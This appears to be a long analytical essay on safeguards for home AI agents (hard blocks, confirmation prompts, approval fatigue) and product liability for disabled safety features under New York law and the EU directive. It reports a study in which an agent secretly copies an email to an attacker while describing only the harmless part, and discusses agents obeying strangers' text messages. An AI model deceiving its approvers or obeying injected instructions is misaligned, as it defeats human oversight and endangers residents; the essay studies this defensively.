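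At home, hard blocks suit actions that nobody needs an agent to perform and that a person can still do by hand, such as silencing every smoke alarm or disarming the burglar alarm on instructions in a text message. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly lists "broad or persistent security weakening" among the actions its reviewer should block. The refusal should include what the resident can do instead, such as using the alarm panel in the hall.

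An agent that is repeatedly blocked also needs the user's attention. Claude Code stops and prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In a home, repeated blocks could mean that a rule was badly chosen or that the agent is following someone else's instructions.

### What a prompt should show

A resident who reads every word of a prompt can still approve the wrong action, because the agent may have written the prompt. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user tells an agent to email a report to his boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address but describes only the email to the boss. All 15 language models that acted as approvers approved the request when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a prompt that the system had generated from the actual command.

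Over a larger set of examples, the models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the system's prompt. With the system's prompt, they also refused 16% of harmless requests. Most of those refusals were due to placeholder text the researchers had left in the messages, and without them the rate would have been about 2%. These results are good evidence about automated reviewers, but people may skim a prompt that a language model reads in full.

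The approval should also apply only to the action on the screen. Under European payment rules, the code that approves a payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer has seen. In four of the eight agent approval mechanisms that Kodathala's team could test, someone could change the action after the user had approved it. A resident might approve unlocking the door for 30 seconds, and the agent might then leave it unlocked until morning. In the team's own design, the system stores the exact command, shows it to the user and runs only the stored version.

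In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people also approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. The researchers recommend that prompts quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and let the user check the evidence. They include the evidence because an error in the summary could mislead people. Their summary didn't help when the harm depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with it, the same number as with a plain log.

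For the courier's request, a prompt based on both papers might contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Unlock the front door for 30 seconds | The platform will run this command and no other |
| Origin | Text message at 18:02 from a number you haven't seen before | The name "Courier" proves nothing |
| The resident's own rule | "Only let in people I know" | She may have forgotten it |
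| Combined effect | The agent turned off the hall alarm at 17:40, so it won't sound | The danger comes partly from an earlier step |
| What is unknown | The platform can't confirm that a delivery is due | Silence could look like reassurance |

The prompt should hide the agent's own explanation unless the resident asks for it, and should label it as unverified when it is shown. In the simulations, an approver that trusted the agent's words let through 54% of attacks even when the accurate details were on the same screen. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The language models did equally well with and without it.

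### One home for a week

Suppose an agent performs 280 actions a week, or 40 a day, in a home whose platform lets agents unlock doors. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Actions | Number | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Lights, blinds and music | 203 | Runs them freely |
| Heating between 16 and 22 degrees | 42 | Runs them freely |
| Preheating the oven (3) and closing the water valve during a leak (1) | 4 | Runs them with notice, which for the oven comes an hour ahead |
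| Unlocking the door for the cleaner | 1 | Runs it with notice under a permission that expires |
| Steps in a plan the resident approved | 12 | Runs them as listed |
| Other commands, such as starting the washing machine | 11 | Runs them after an automated check |
| Heating an empty garage to 30 degrees and disarming the burglar alarm on a stranger's instruction | 2 | Refuses them and lists them in a weekly summary |
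| Actions that need a person's decision | 5 | Asks first |

The resident sees these five prompts:

- **Monday, a new smart plug.** The platform can't tell whether the plug powers a lamp or a heater. She can, and her answer decides which tier the plug belongs to from then on.
- **Wednesday, the courier.** Nobody can undo a stranger's entry, and the request came from an unknown number. She refuses it.
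- **Thursday, the oven.** She has asked for a fourteen-hour roast, so the agent wants to extend the twelve-hour shutoff once. It asks because a request for a roast is not a request to weaken a safeguard.
- **Friday, the water valve.** The agent closed the valve without asking because waiting would have let more water out. Before it reopens the valve, someone has to confirm that the pipe is repaired.
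- **Saturday, the night away.** The agent presents its plan, which counts as one action here in addition to its 12 steps. The resident checks that the heating will stay warm enough to protect the pipes.

The fullest prompt in Hossain's study took a median of 33 seconds. At that rate, the five prompts take under three minutes, and asking about every action would take 22 minutes a day.

Most weeks, unlike this one, would have no harmful request, and over a year the resident would approve about 250 harmless prompts. The phone users in Vance's study became less careful even with fewer than five warnings a day, and no study seems to have tested five a week over several years. The platform therefore needs to check whether she is still reading the prompts.

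### Checking whether a tier still works

A platform already records how often residents refuse prompts. A falling refusal rate can mean either that residents have stopped reading the prompts or that the agent has improved, so the rate is most useful for comparing different kinds of request. If residents refuse unlock requests from unknown numbers no more often than unlock requests for the cleaner, they are probably not reading the line that shows where the request came from.

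Response times need the same kind of comparison. A resident who approves the cleaner in two seconds may be expecting her. But if the resident answers every request in two seconds, including one with five unfamiliar lines of text, they can't have read that text. A long delay doesn't prove that the resident was reading, since they may have left their phone in another room, so the platform should count only the time the prompt is open on the screen.

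Only test prompts, such as the planted request about the smoke alarm, measure the catch rate directly. Four tests a year are too few to measure one person's rate accurately, because a resident who refuses half of all harmful requests would still approve all four about 6% of the time. But one test in each of 1,000 homes would measure the average catch rate to within about three percentage points.

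The developer should decide in advance what test result would count as failure. In the earlier example, an unlock prompt was worth showing only if residents caught at least 10% of harmful requests. If tests showed 6%, making the prompt louder would probably help only briefly. The developer could instead remove other prompts, require a different action to confirm, or block unlock requests from unknown sources.

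A serious objection to test prompts is that they annoy and deceive the people they are meant to protect. A false request to turn off a smoke alarm could frighten someone who is at work while her children are at home. Tests also add to the interruptions that cause fatigue. Worse, residents who know about the tests may mistake a real attack for one. They might correctly refuse the courier but not check who is at the door.

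General consent given months earlier makes a deceptive test more acceptable, but the test is still deceptive. Asking for consent can also skew the results, because people who agree to tests may be more careful than those who don't. A platform can reduce the harm by testing each home only once or twice a year, avoiding requests that suggest an emergency, and explaining the test as soon as the resident answers. Two tests would add less than 1% to the 260 prompts the resident sees in a year.

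A weekly list of approved actions, with the question "Did you want all of these?", involves no deception. Residents would recognize some mistakes in it but miss others, because someone who approved the courier without reading may also skim the list. Test prompts are therefore worth using only where a failed tier could do serious harm.

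## Liability when a user disables a safety feature

Liability often depends on *foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably expect. A platform that tests its prompts will learn how many residents approve harmful requests. If an accident follows, an injured person's lawyer may ask how the platform responded to that figure.

The leading American cases on disabled safeguards concern machines in factories, shops and farms. They contain the arguments both sides would use if someone switched off an oven's shutoff in an app, but they don't settle who would be liable.

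### What the injured person has to show

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarized it in 1998 in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which courts can choose to follow.

Under the Restatement, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. The same test applies to instructions and warnings, where the defect is called a *failure to warn*. A warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

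Under the Restatement, misuse or modification of a product may show that the product was not defective, that something else caused the injury, or that somebody else should bear part of the loss. Some states go further and give the manufacturer a defence if the user made a *substantial modification*, a change that turns a safe product into a dangerous one.

Under *comparative fault*, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility and the injured person's damages are reduced by their own percentage. An older rule, contributory negligence, barred the whole claim if the injured person had been careless at all.

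### The cut gate

In 1971, a plastic moulding machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks. The machine had come with a safety gate across the moving parts and an interlock that stopped it from running while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. A worker could then reach inside while the gate was shut and the machine was running.

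The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen them in other machines at the plant, and it had refused in a letter to change the gate. The jury assigned it 40% of the responsibility.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (Cooke, 1980), New York's highest court overturned a verdict against Reed-Prentice. It held that a manufacturer is not liable if someone substantially alters a safe product after the sale and the alteration causes the injury, even if the manufacturer could foresee the alteration. A manufacturer must design a product that is safe when sold, but not one "that is impossible to abuse".

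Judge Fuchsberg dissented because the customer could not make its beads on this machine without cutting the gate. An expert had described two safer designs for the machine, which sold for $28,000. One required the operator to keep both hands on widely spaced buttons and would have cost $200. The other would have cost $400 to $500. In the terms of ISO 14119, the machine failed at the third step because nobody could do the job with the safeguard intact.

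The majority feared that the opposite rule would make manufacturers pay for every injury involving their products. Cooke conceded that workers' compensation law often prevents an injured employee from suing the employer who created the danger, but he did not think this justified making the manufacturer pay. The rule is less harsh in a home, where an injured neighbour can usually sue the resident who disabled the safeguard, though the resident may have no money or insurance.

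### The guard made to come off

In June 1975, Pablo Lopez was driving a forklift in a warehouse when a large roll of paper fell from it onto him and left him quadriplegic. His employer had removed the overhead guard that came with the forklift. The manufacturer, Clark Equipment, relied in its defense on the decision about the cut gate.

In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), the New York Appellate Division let the claim against Clark, the forklift's manufacturer, go to a jury. Because the guard was easy to remove and the forklift could do more without it, the court said a jury had to decide what uses Clark had intended and whether the product was reasonably safe. The New York Court of Appeals agreed in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), citing evidence that Clark had "purposefully manufactured" the forklift "to permit its use without the safety guard". Neither court decided that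 Clark was liable.

Later rulings kept this exception narrow. In *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery*, a guard swung on a hinge for cleaning and maintenance, but the injured man had not shown that the machine could do more without the guard or that its maker intended people to run it that way. In *Darsan v. Guncalito Corp* (1989), the New York Appellate Division dismissed a design claim over a grinder whose guard was "sealed in".

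A manufacturer may also have good reasons to let users work without a guard. New York Appellate Digest's *Absence of a Safety Device Which Would Reduce the Functionality* reports a ruling on a table saw that lacked an interlock to prevent it from running unguarded. The court found no design defect because the interlock would have made the saw useless for some cuts.

Sometimes the buyer decides against a safety device before the product is even delivered. Wilson Elser's *Optional Safety Features Let the Sophisticated Purchaser Decide* (2014), a post by a law firm, sets out the conditions New York's highest court laid down in 1999 for treating such a product as free of defects:

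- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly.
- The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device in some normal uses.
- The buyer can weigh the benefits and risks of going without it in the intended use.

A factory buying its tenth press may meet all of these conditions. Most residents would not meet the first, because few people know thoroughly how an oven behaves when it runs for two days. Ticking a checkbox labeled "I understand the risks" would not give them that knowledge.

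### A duty to warn about the missing guard

Luis Liriano, 17, had worked in a grocery store's meat department for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand in 1993. Doctors amputated the hand and part of the forearm. The manufacturer, Hobart, had riveted a guard to the grinder, but the store had removed it. The grinder had no warning about using it without the guard. Hobart began putting such warnings on new grinders in 1962 and later learned that some buyers were removing the guards.

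The trial court dismissed the design claim but let the jury consider the missing warning. A federal appeals court then asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn when the substantial modification defence protected it from a design claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the court said yes, because the reasons for not requiring manufacturers to design against later changes are weaker or absent when they only have to warn.

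The federal court then upheld the verdict against Hobart in 1999. It reasoned that a warning can be useful even when the danger is obvious, since a new worker may see that a grinder is dangerous without knowing that it is supposed to have a guard. A household equivalent would be a message on the oven's display, "Automatic shutoff is off", to alert a guest who assumes it is on.

The jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store. In a partial retrial, a second jury found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

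Liriano did not have to prove that he would have obeyed a warning, because the court inferred it from the accident and left Hobart to show otherwise. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, object that he could not read English and that the grinder had already lost another warning label, which told users to keep their fingers out. These objections are serious, even though Bowbeer and Killoran were hardly neutral, since one was a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M and the other a partner in a law firm.

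Some courts apply a "heeding presumption", which assumes that people would have read and followed an adequate warning. Critics dispute this presumption, and the experiments on habituation make it doubtful for a warning that appears every day. A maker could use the same experiments to argue that one more message would have changed nothing. That argument is risky because if the maker knew that people ignored its warnings, the injured person can argue that it should have changed the design.

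A warning does not help someone who already knows about the danger, and the warning claim in *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery* failed for that reason. A resident who turned off her oven's shutoff yesterday could hardly complain that nobody told her it was off, but she might if she had turned it off a year ago and forgotten.

### The shield that wore out

In 1996, Peter Smith, a grape farmer, bought a tractor-powered post-hole digger. A plastic shield covered a rotating joint near its gearbox. The shield sometimes hit the ground when he dug deep, and after two or three years it began to break off. He reattached it several times with larger washers, then removed it for good. A replacement cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he thought it would only break again.

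In 2004 he lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, helped steady it. Her jacket caught on the exposed joint and the machine tore off her right arm. The jury awarded about $8.8 million and divided the responsibility as follows.

| Who | Share |
|---|---|
| CNH, the distributor | 35% |
| SMC, the manufacturer | 30% |
| Smith, who removed the shield | 30% |
| Bowers's stepfather | 3% |
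| The dealer | 2% |

CNH and the dealer appealed, relying on the case of the cut gate. Abdus-Salaam (2014), in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, upheld the verdict. Plastic Jewel had cut a working gate to suit its production, whereas Smith had removed a shield that no longer protected anyone. The substantial modification defence covers products that were safe when sold, and there was evidence that this one was not. An SMC engineer said that the shield had occasionally touched the ground in field tests, but the company never tested how much contact with the ground it could withstand.

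Judge Smith thought the case was obviously like the earlier one. Large decals told users not to operate the digger without its shield, and the farmer had ignored them to save $40. He thought the jury had put two thirds of the blame on the companies because they had more money.

Ordinary use wore out the shield in this case, and it may also make confirmation prompts less effective, as the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers suggests. A lawyer could argue that a safeguard that stops working after normal use was defective from the start, particularly if the developer never tested it over time. Under that argument, a resident who approves the fortieth prompt without reading it would be closer to the farmer whose shield broke than to the factory in the saw case.

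The parallel has limits. Abdus-Salaam did not accept that every safety device must last as long as the product, and suggested that the result might have been different for a well-designed shield that the maker expected owners to replace. A prompt also remains readable however often it appears, so a court could decide that the resident chose not to read it.

### New Jersey's foreseeability rule

New Jersey took a different approach. Manuel Soler's employer had changed a die-casting machine to start each cycle automatically instead of when someone pressed a button. The employer had also added a safety gate, because the machine came without one. The machine closed on Soler's hand while he was clearing a jam.

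In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (Handler, 1984), the court held that a manufacturer can be liable even after a substantial change to its product, if the change was foreseeable and the manufacturer could have prevented or reduced the danger. The manufacturer can also be liable if an original defect, here the missing gate and interlock, contributed to the accident along with the change. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide.

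On the same day, the court applied this rule to a gas heater. A salvage yard had removed the heater's safety shutoff about 15 years earlier and was running the heater at roughly 100 times the intended gas pressure when it burned Fred Brown, an employee. Brown's expert testified that people in the industry knew such heaters were abused this way, and proposed a left-handed screw thread that would have made the shutoff harder to remove and cost a few pennies more. The company replied that repairers would not stock the unusual parts.

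Handler (1984) expressly rejected New York's approach in *Brown v. United States Stove Co*. The test is whether a reasonable manufacturer could have expected the change, given the industry's general experience at the time, so complaints in the company's own files are not decisive. New Jersey Courts likewise tell juries, in their model instructions, that a misuse can be reasonably foreseeable even if the manufacturer did not foresee it.

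The heater's manufacturer still won. Brown had shown only that another thread would have made the shutoff "more difficult" to remove, and people who had misused the heater for so long would probably have removed it anyway. Judge Schreiber agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He wrote that almost any human act is foreseeable and that every buyer would have to pay for a design that guards against misuse by a few.

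Research on defeated safeguards would matter far more in New Jersey than in New York. In New York, a manufacturer could win even if it admitted that it expected customers to cut the gate. In New Jersey, surveys of how often people defeat machine guards would help to show that the manufacturer should have expected this. The injured person must still show that another design would probably have made a difference, and Brown's claim failed on that point.

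### Whether an "off" switch is a gate or a guard

A switch in the maker's own app that turns off an oven's shutoff looks much more like the forklift's guard than the cut gate. The maker created and labelled the switch and decided what the oven would do afterwards. The user can turn off the shutoff without damaging anything, and doing so allows uses the shutoff would prevent, such as a fourteen-hour roast. New York courts have also described the exception as covering products made to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature. An app that suggested turning off the shutoff whenever a recipe ran long would come close to encouraging such use.

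Other ways around the shutoff are less clear.

| How the resident gets past the shutoff | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the switch in the maker's app | The removable guard | The maker built this way of using the oven |
| Enters a technician's code that she found online | Uncertain | The maker built the code, but for repairs, like the hinge for cleaning |
| Installs altered software | The cut gate | She changed the product itself |
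| Asks an agent, which uses a command the maker offers to other software | The removable guard | The command exists because the maker allowed it |

If a court treats the switch like a removable guard, the maker loses an argument that would have ended the case, but it is not automatically liable. The jury must then weigh the risk against the burden of a safer design, which is usually lighter for software than for hardware. A mechanical change may add to the price of every machine, whereas an option that extends the shutoff once and then restores it costs money to develop but almost nothing to copy. The maker could respond that some owners need a lasting change, and that a mandatory shutoff might make the oven unusable for a disabled user or an observant Jew.

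The New York rule is harder to apply when an agent disables the safeguard. Cooke based the rule on the "willful choice" of a third party who consciously bypasses a safeguard. If the resident says "make sure the roast doesn't stop" and the agent permanently turns off the shutoff, she may have made no such choice. The agent's developer might then look more like the party that altered the product than she does.

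Under the rule, courts also judge a product's safety as of when it was sold. That suits a moulding machine, which its maker may never see again. A connected oven can report to its maker that its shutoff has been disabled for three months, and the maker can update the oven's software, as Nest did when it turned off the gesture feature on its smoke alarms. New York's cases from 1980 to 2014 do not settle what a maker should do when it knows a user has disabled a safety feature.

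### Override in Tesla's Autopilot

Cars are a more modern test because their safeguards are partly software and drivers can override them in a moment. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the parked car. The driver had dropped his phone. As he reached for it, his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

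In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla* to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury therefore held Tesla liable despite the driver's override, though it assigned the driver twice as much of the blame. The verdict is limited evidence of how other cases will go, because juries don't explain their reasoning and a verdict doesn't bind other courts. The driver also hadn't disabled anything in advance. He pressed the pedal, a momentary override that the car allowed, which is closer to carelessly approving a prompt than to leaving a safety feature off for months.

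Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA, the road safety agency, found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added more alerts. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update in April 2024, after more crashes. The agency noted that part of the remedy worked only if owners opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

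NHTSA was thus asking whether the remedy was good enough if users could so easily do without it, the same question that arose about the forklift's safeguard in *Lopez*. A recall does not establish that a manufacturer owes damages, but it puts the manufacturer on notice, which makes it hard to claim afterward that the misuse was unforeseeable. More alerts may also be a poor remedy for inattention if drivers get used to them.

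### The European directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An oven sold in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules even if it starts a fire in 2030.

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a company's servers. An agent can therefore itself be a defective product. Free and open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer's add-on for Home Assistant may fall outside the directive.

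Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration. Approving a prompt unread after dozens of similar ones fits that description fairly well, but installing altered software to defeat a safety shutoff probably does not.

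Two other provisions suit a connected home. The first requires the court to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with this one, including by connecting them. An oven maker that invites agents to send commands would struggle to argue that such commands were unforeseeable. The second requires the court to assess the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates has kept some control. This largely avoids the problem with New York's focus on the moment of sale.

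Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if a defect and the injured person's own fault together caused the damage. If a defect and someone else's act together caused it, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount, but may then try to recover part of it from the other party under national law.

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in some cases. For instance, a court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Other European laws can therefore affect a claim even though they don't themselves award compensation:

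- **The Machinery Regulation** applies from 20 January 2027. Designers must allow for misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, and guards must not be easy to bypass. It leaves out most electrical household appliances, so it would cover the moulding machine but not an ordinary electric oven.
- **The Cyber Resilience Act** covers connected products and their software. Manufacturers must supply them with secure default settings and tell users about foreseeable misuse that could create a significant cybersecurity risk. Duties to report security problems have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the rest follow on 11 December 2027. The act is relevant if an intruder turns off the shutoff, but hardly if the resident does.
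- **The AI Act** has developers of high-risk systems assess foreseeable misuse, including misuse that arises when their system interacts with others. Those duties do not apply yet, and many home agents may never count as high-risk.

### The oven and the neighbour

Suppose a resident turns off her oven's twelve-hour shutoff in the maker's app so that she can cook a fourteen-hour roast. She forgets to turn it back on. Three weeks later, she asks her agent to preheat the oven for dinner, then has to stay away overnight. The agent doesn't check the shutoff and doesn't turn the oven off. Early the next morning, after the shutoff would have turned the oven off, it starts a fire that burns the neighbour, whose losses come to $1 million.

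In New York, the neighbour could sue the resident for negligence, less for asking the oven to cook dinner and then being delayed than for leaving the automatic shutoff disabled. He could also sue the maker, claiming that the oven's design was defective. The maker would cite Robinson v. Reed-Prentice, in which a manufacturer was not liable after a buyer cut a hole in a machine's safety gate. The neighbour would cite Lopez v. Precision Papers, in which a design claim could go to a jury because the forklift had been built with a removable guard. If the judge agreed with the neighbour, a jury would decide whether the oven should have turned the shutoff back on after one roast.

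His case on causation would be stronger than Brown's. The salvage yard wanted the heater to run without its shutoff and would probably have found a way around a different thread. This resident wanted the oven to run long only once. A shutoff that turned itself back on would very likely have prevented the fire, because she had no reason to disable it again. In the German survey, operators left most safeguards bypassed after finishing the task that had required the bypass, which suggests that a maker could have foreseen that she would forget.

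The neighbour might also claim failure to warn. The oven could have displayed "Automatic shutoff is off" whenever it started, but nobody was standing in front of it when the agent turned it on. The oven would have had to send the warning to the agent over their connection, and the agent would have had to pass it on or decline to start the oven. The maker and the agent's developer might each argue that the other was responsible for this.

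The developer may argue that its agent is not a product, since the Restatement defines a product mainly as something tangible, though it also includes other things distributed and used in similar ways. The neighbour could instead claim that the developer was negligent in letting the agent run an oven without a time limit.

If, for example, the jury assigned 50% of the responsibility to the resident, 30% to the oven's maker and 20% to the developer, state rules would determine how much the resident could collect from each of the other two. Actual shares are hard to predict. The verdicts assigned 5% in the grinder case and 65% in the digger case to the distributor and manufacturer together.

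| Question | New York | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the disabled shutoff defeat the design claim? | Yes, if it counts as a substantial modification | Only if the oven was safe enough despite the switch, or the switch did not help cause the fire |
| Does the resident's fault reduce what a liable maker owes the neighbour? | It can, depending on the rules for shared responsibility | No |
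| What if the fire burns the resident? | Her damages fall by her share | The court may reduce or refuse them |
| Is the agent a product? | Unsettled | Yes, if someone supplies it commercially |

If the oven and the agent both reached the market after 9 December 2026, the neighbour could claim the whole $1 million from the oven's maker under the directive by proving that the oven was defective. The resident's forgetfulness would not reduce the amount. The neighbour could also claim the full amount from the agent's developer if the agent was defective, but he could not collect it twice.

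The resident would still have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect greater safety from an oven with a switch that disables its automatic shutoff. The maker would argue that the switch was clearly labelled and that he used it as intended. The resident would reply that the maker expected people to disable the shutoff for one meal but gave them no way to disable it for only that long.

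### Blaming the agent

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent leaves the oven on, for example, the developer cannot argue in its defense that nobody told the agent to do so and that the agent decided this by itself.

AB 316 covers users as well as developers, so the resident could not rely on that defence either. It does not make anyone automatically liable. The developer may still argue that the agent did not cause the fire, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the resident or the oven's maker should bear more of the blame. For example, it could blame the oven's maker by showing that the oven reported its shutoff as on when it was off.
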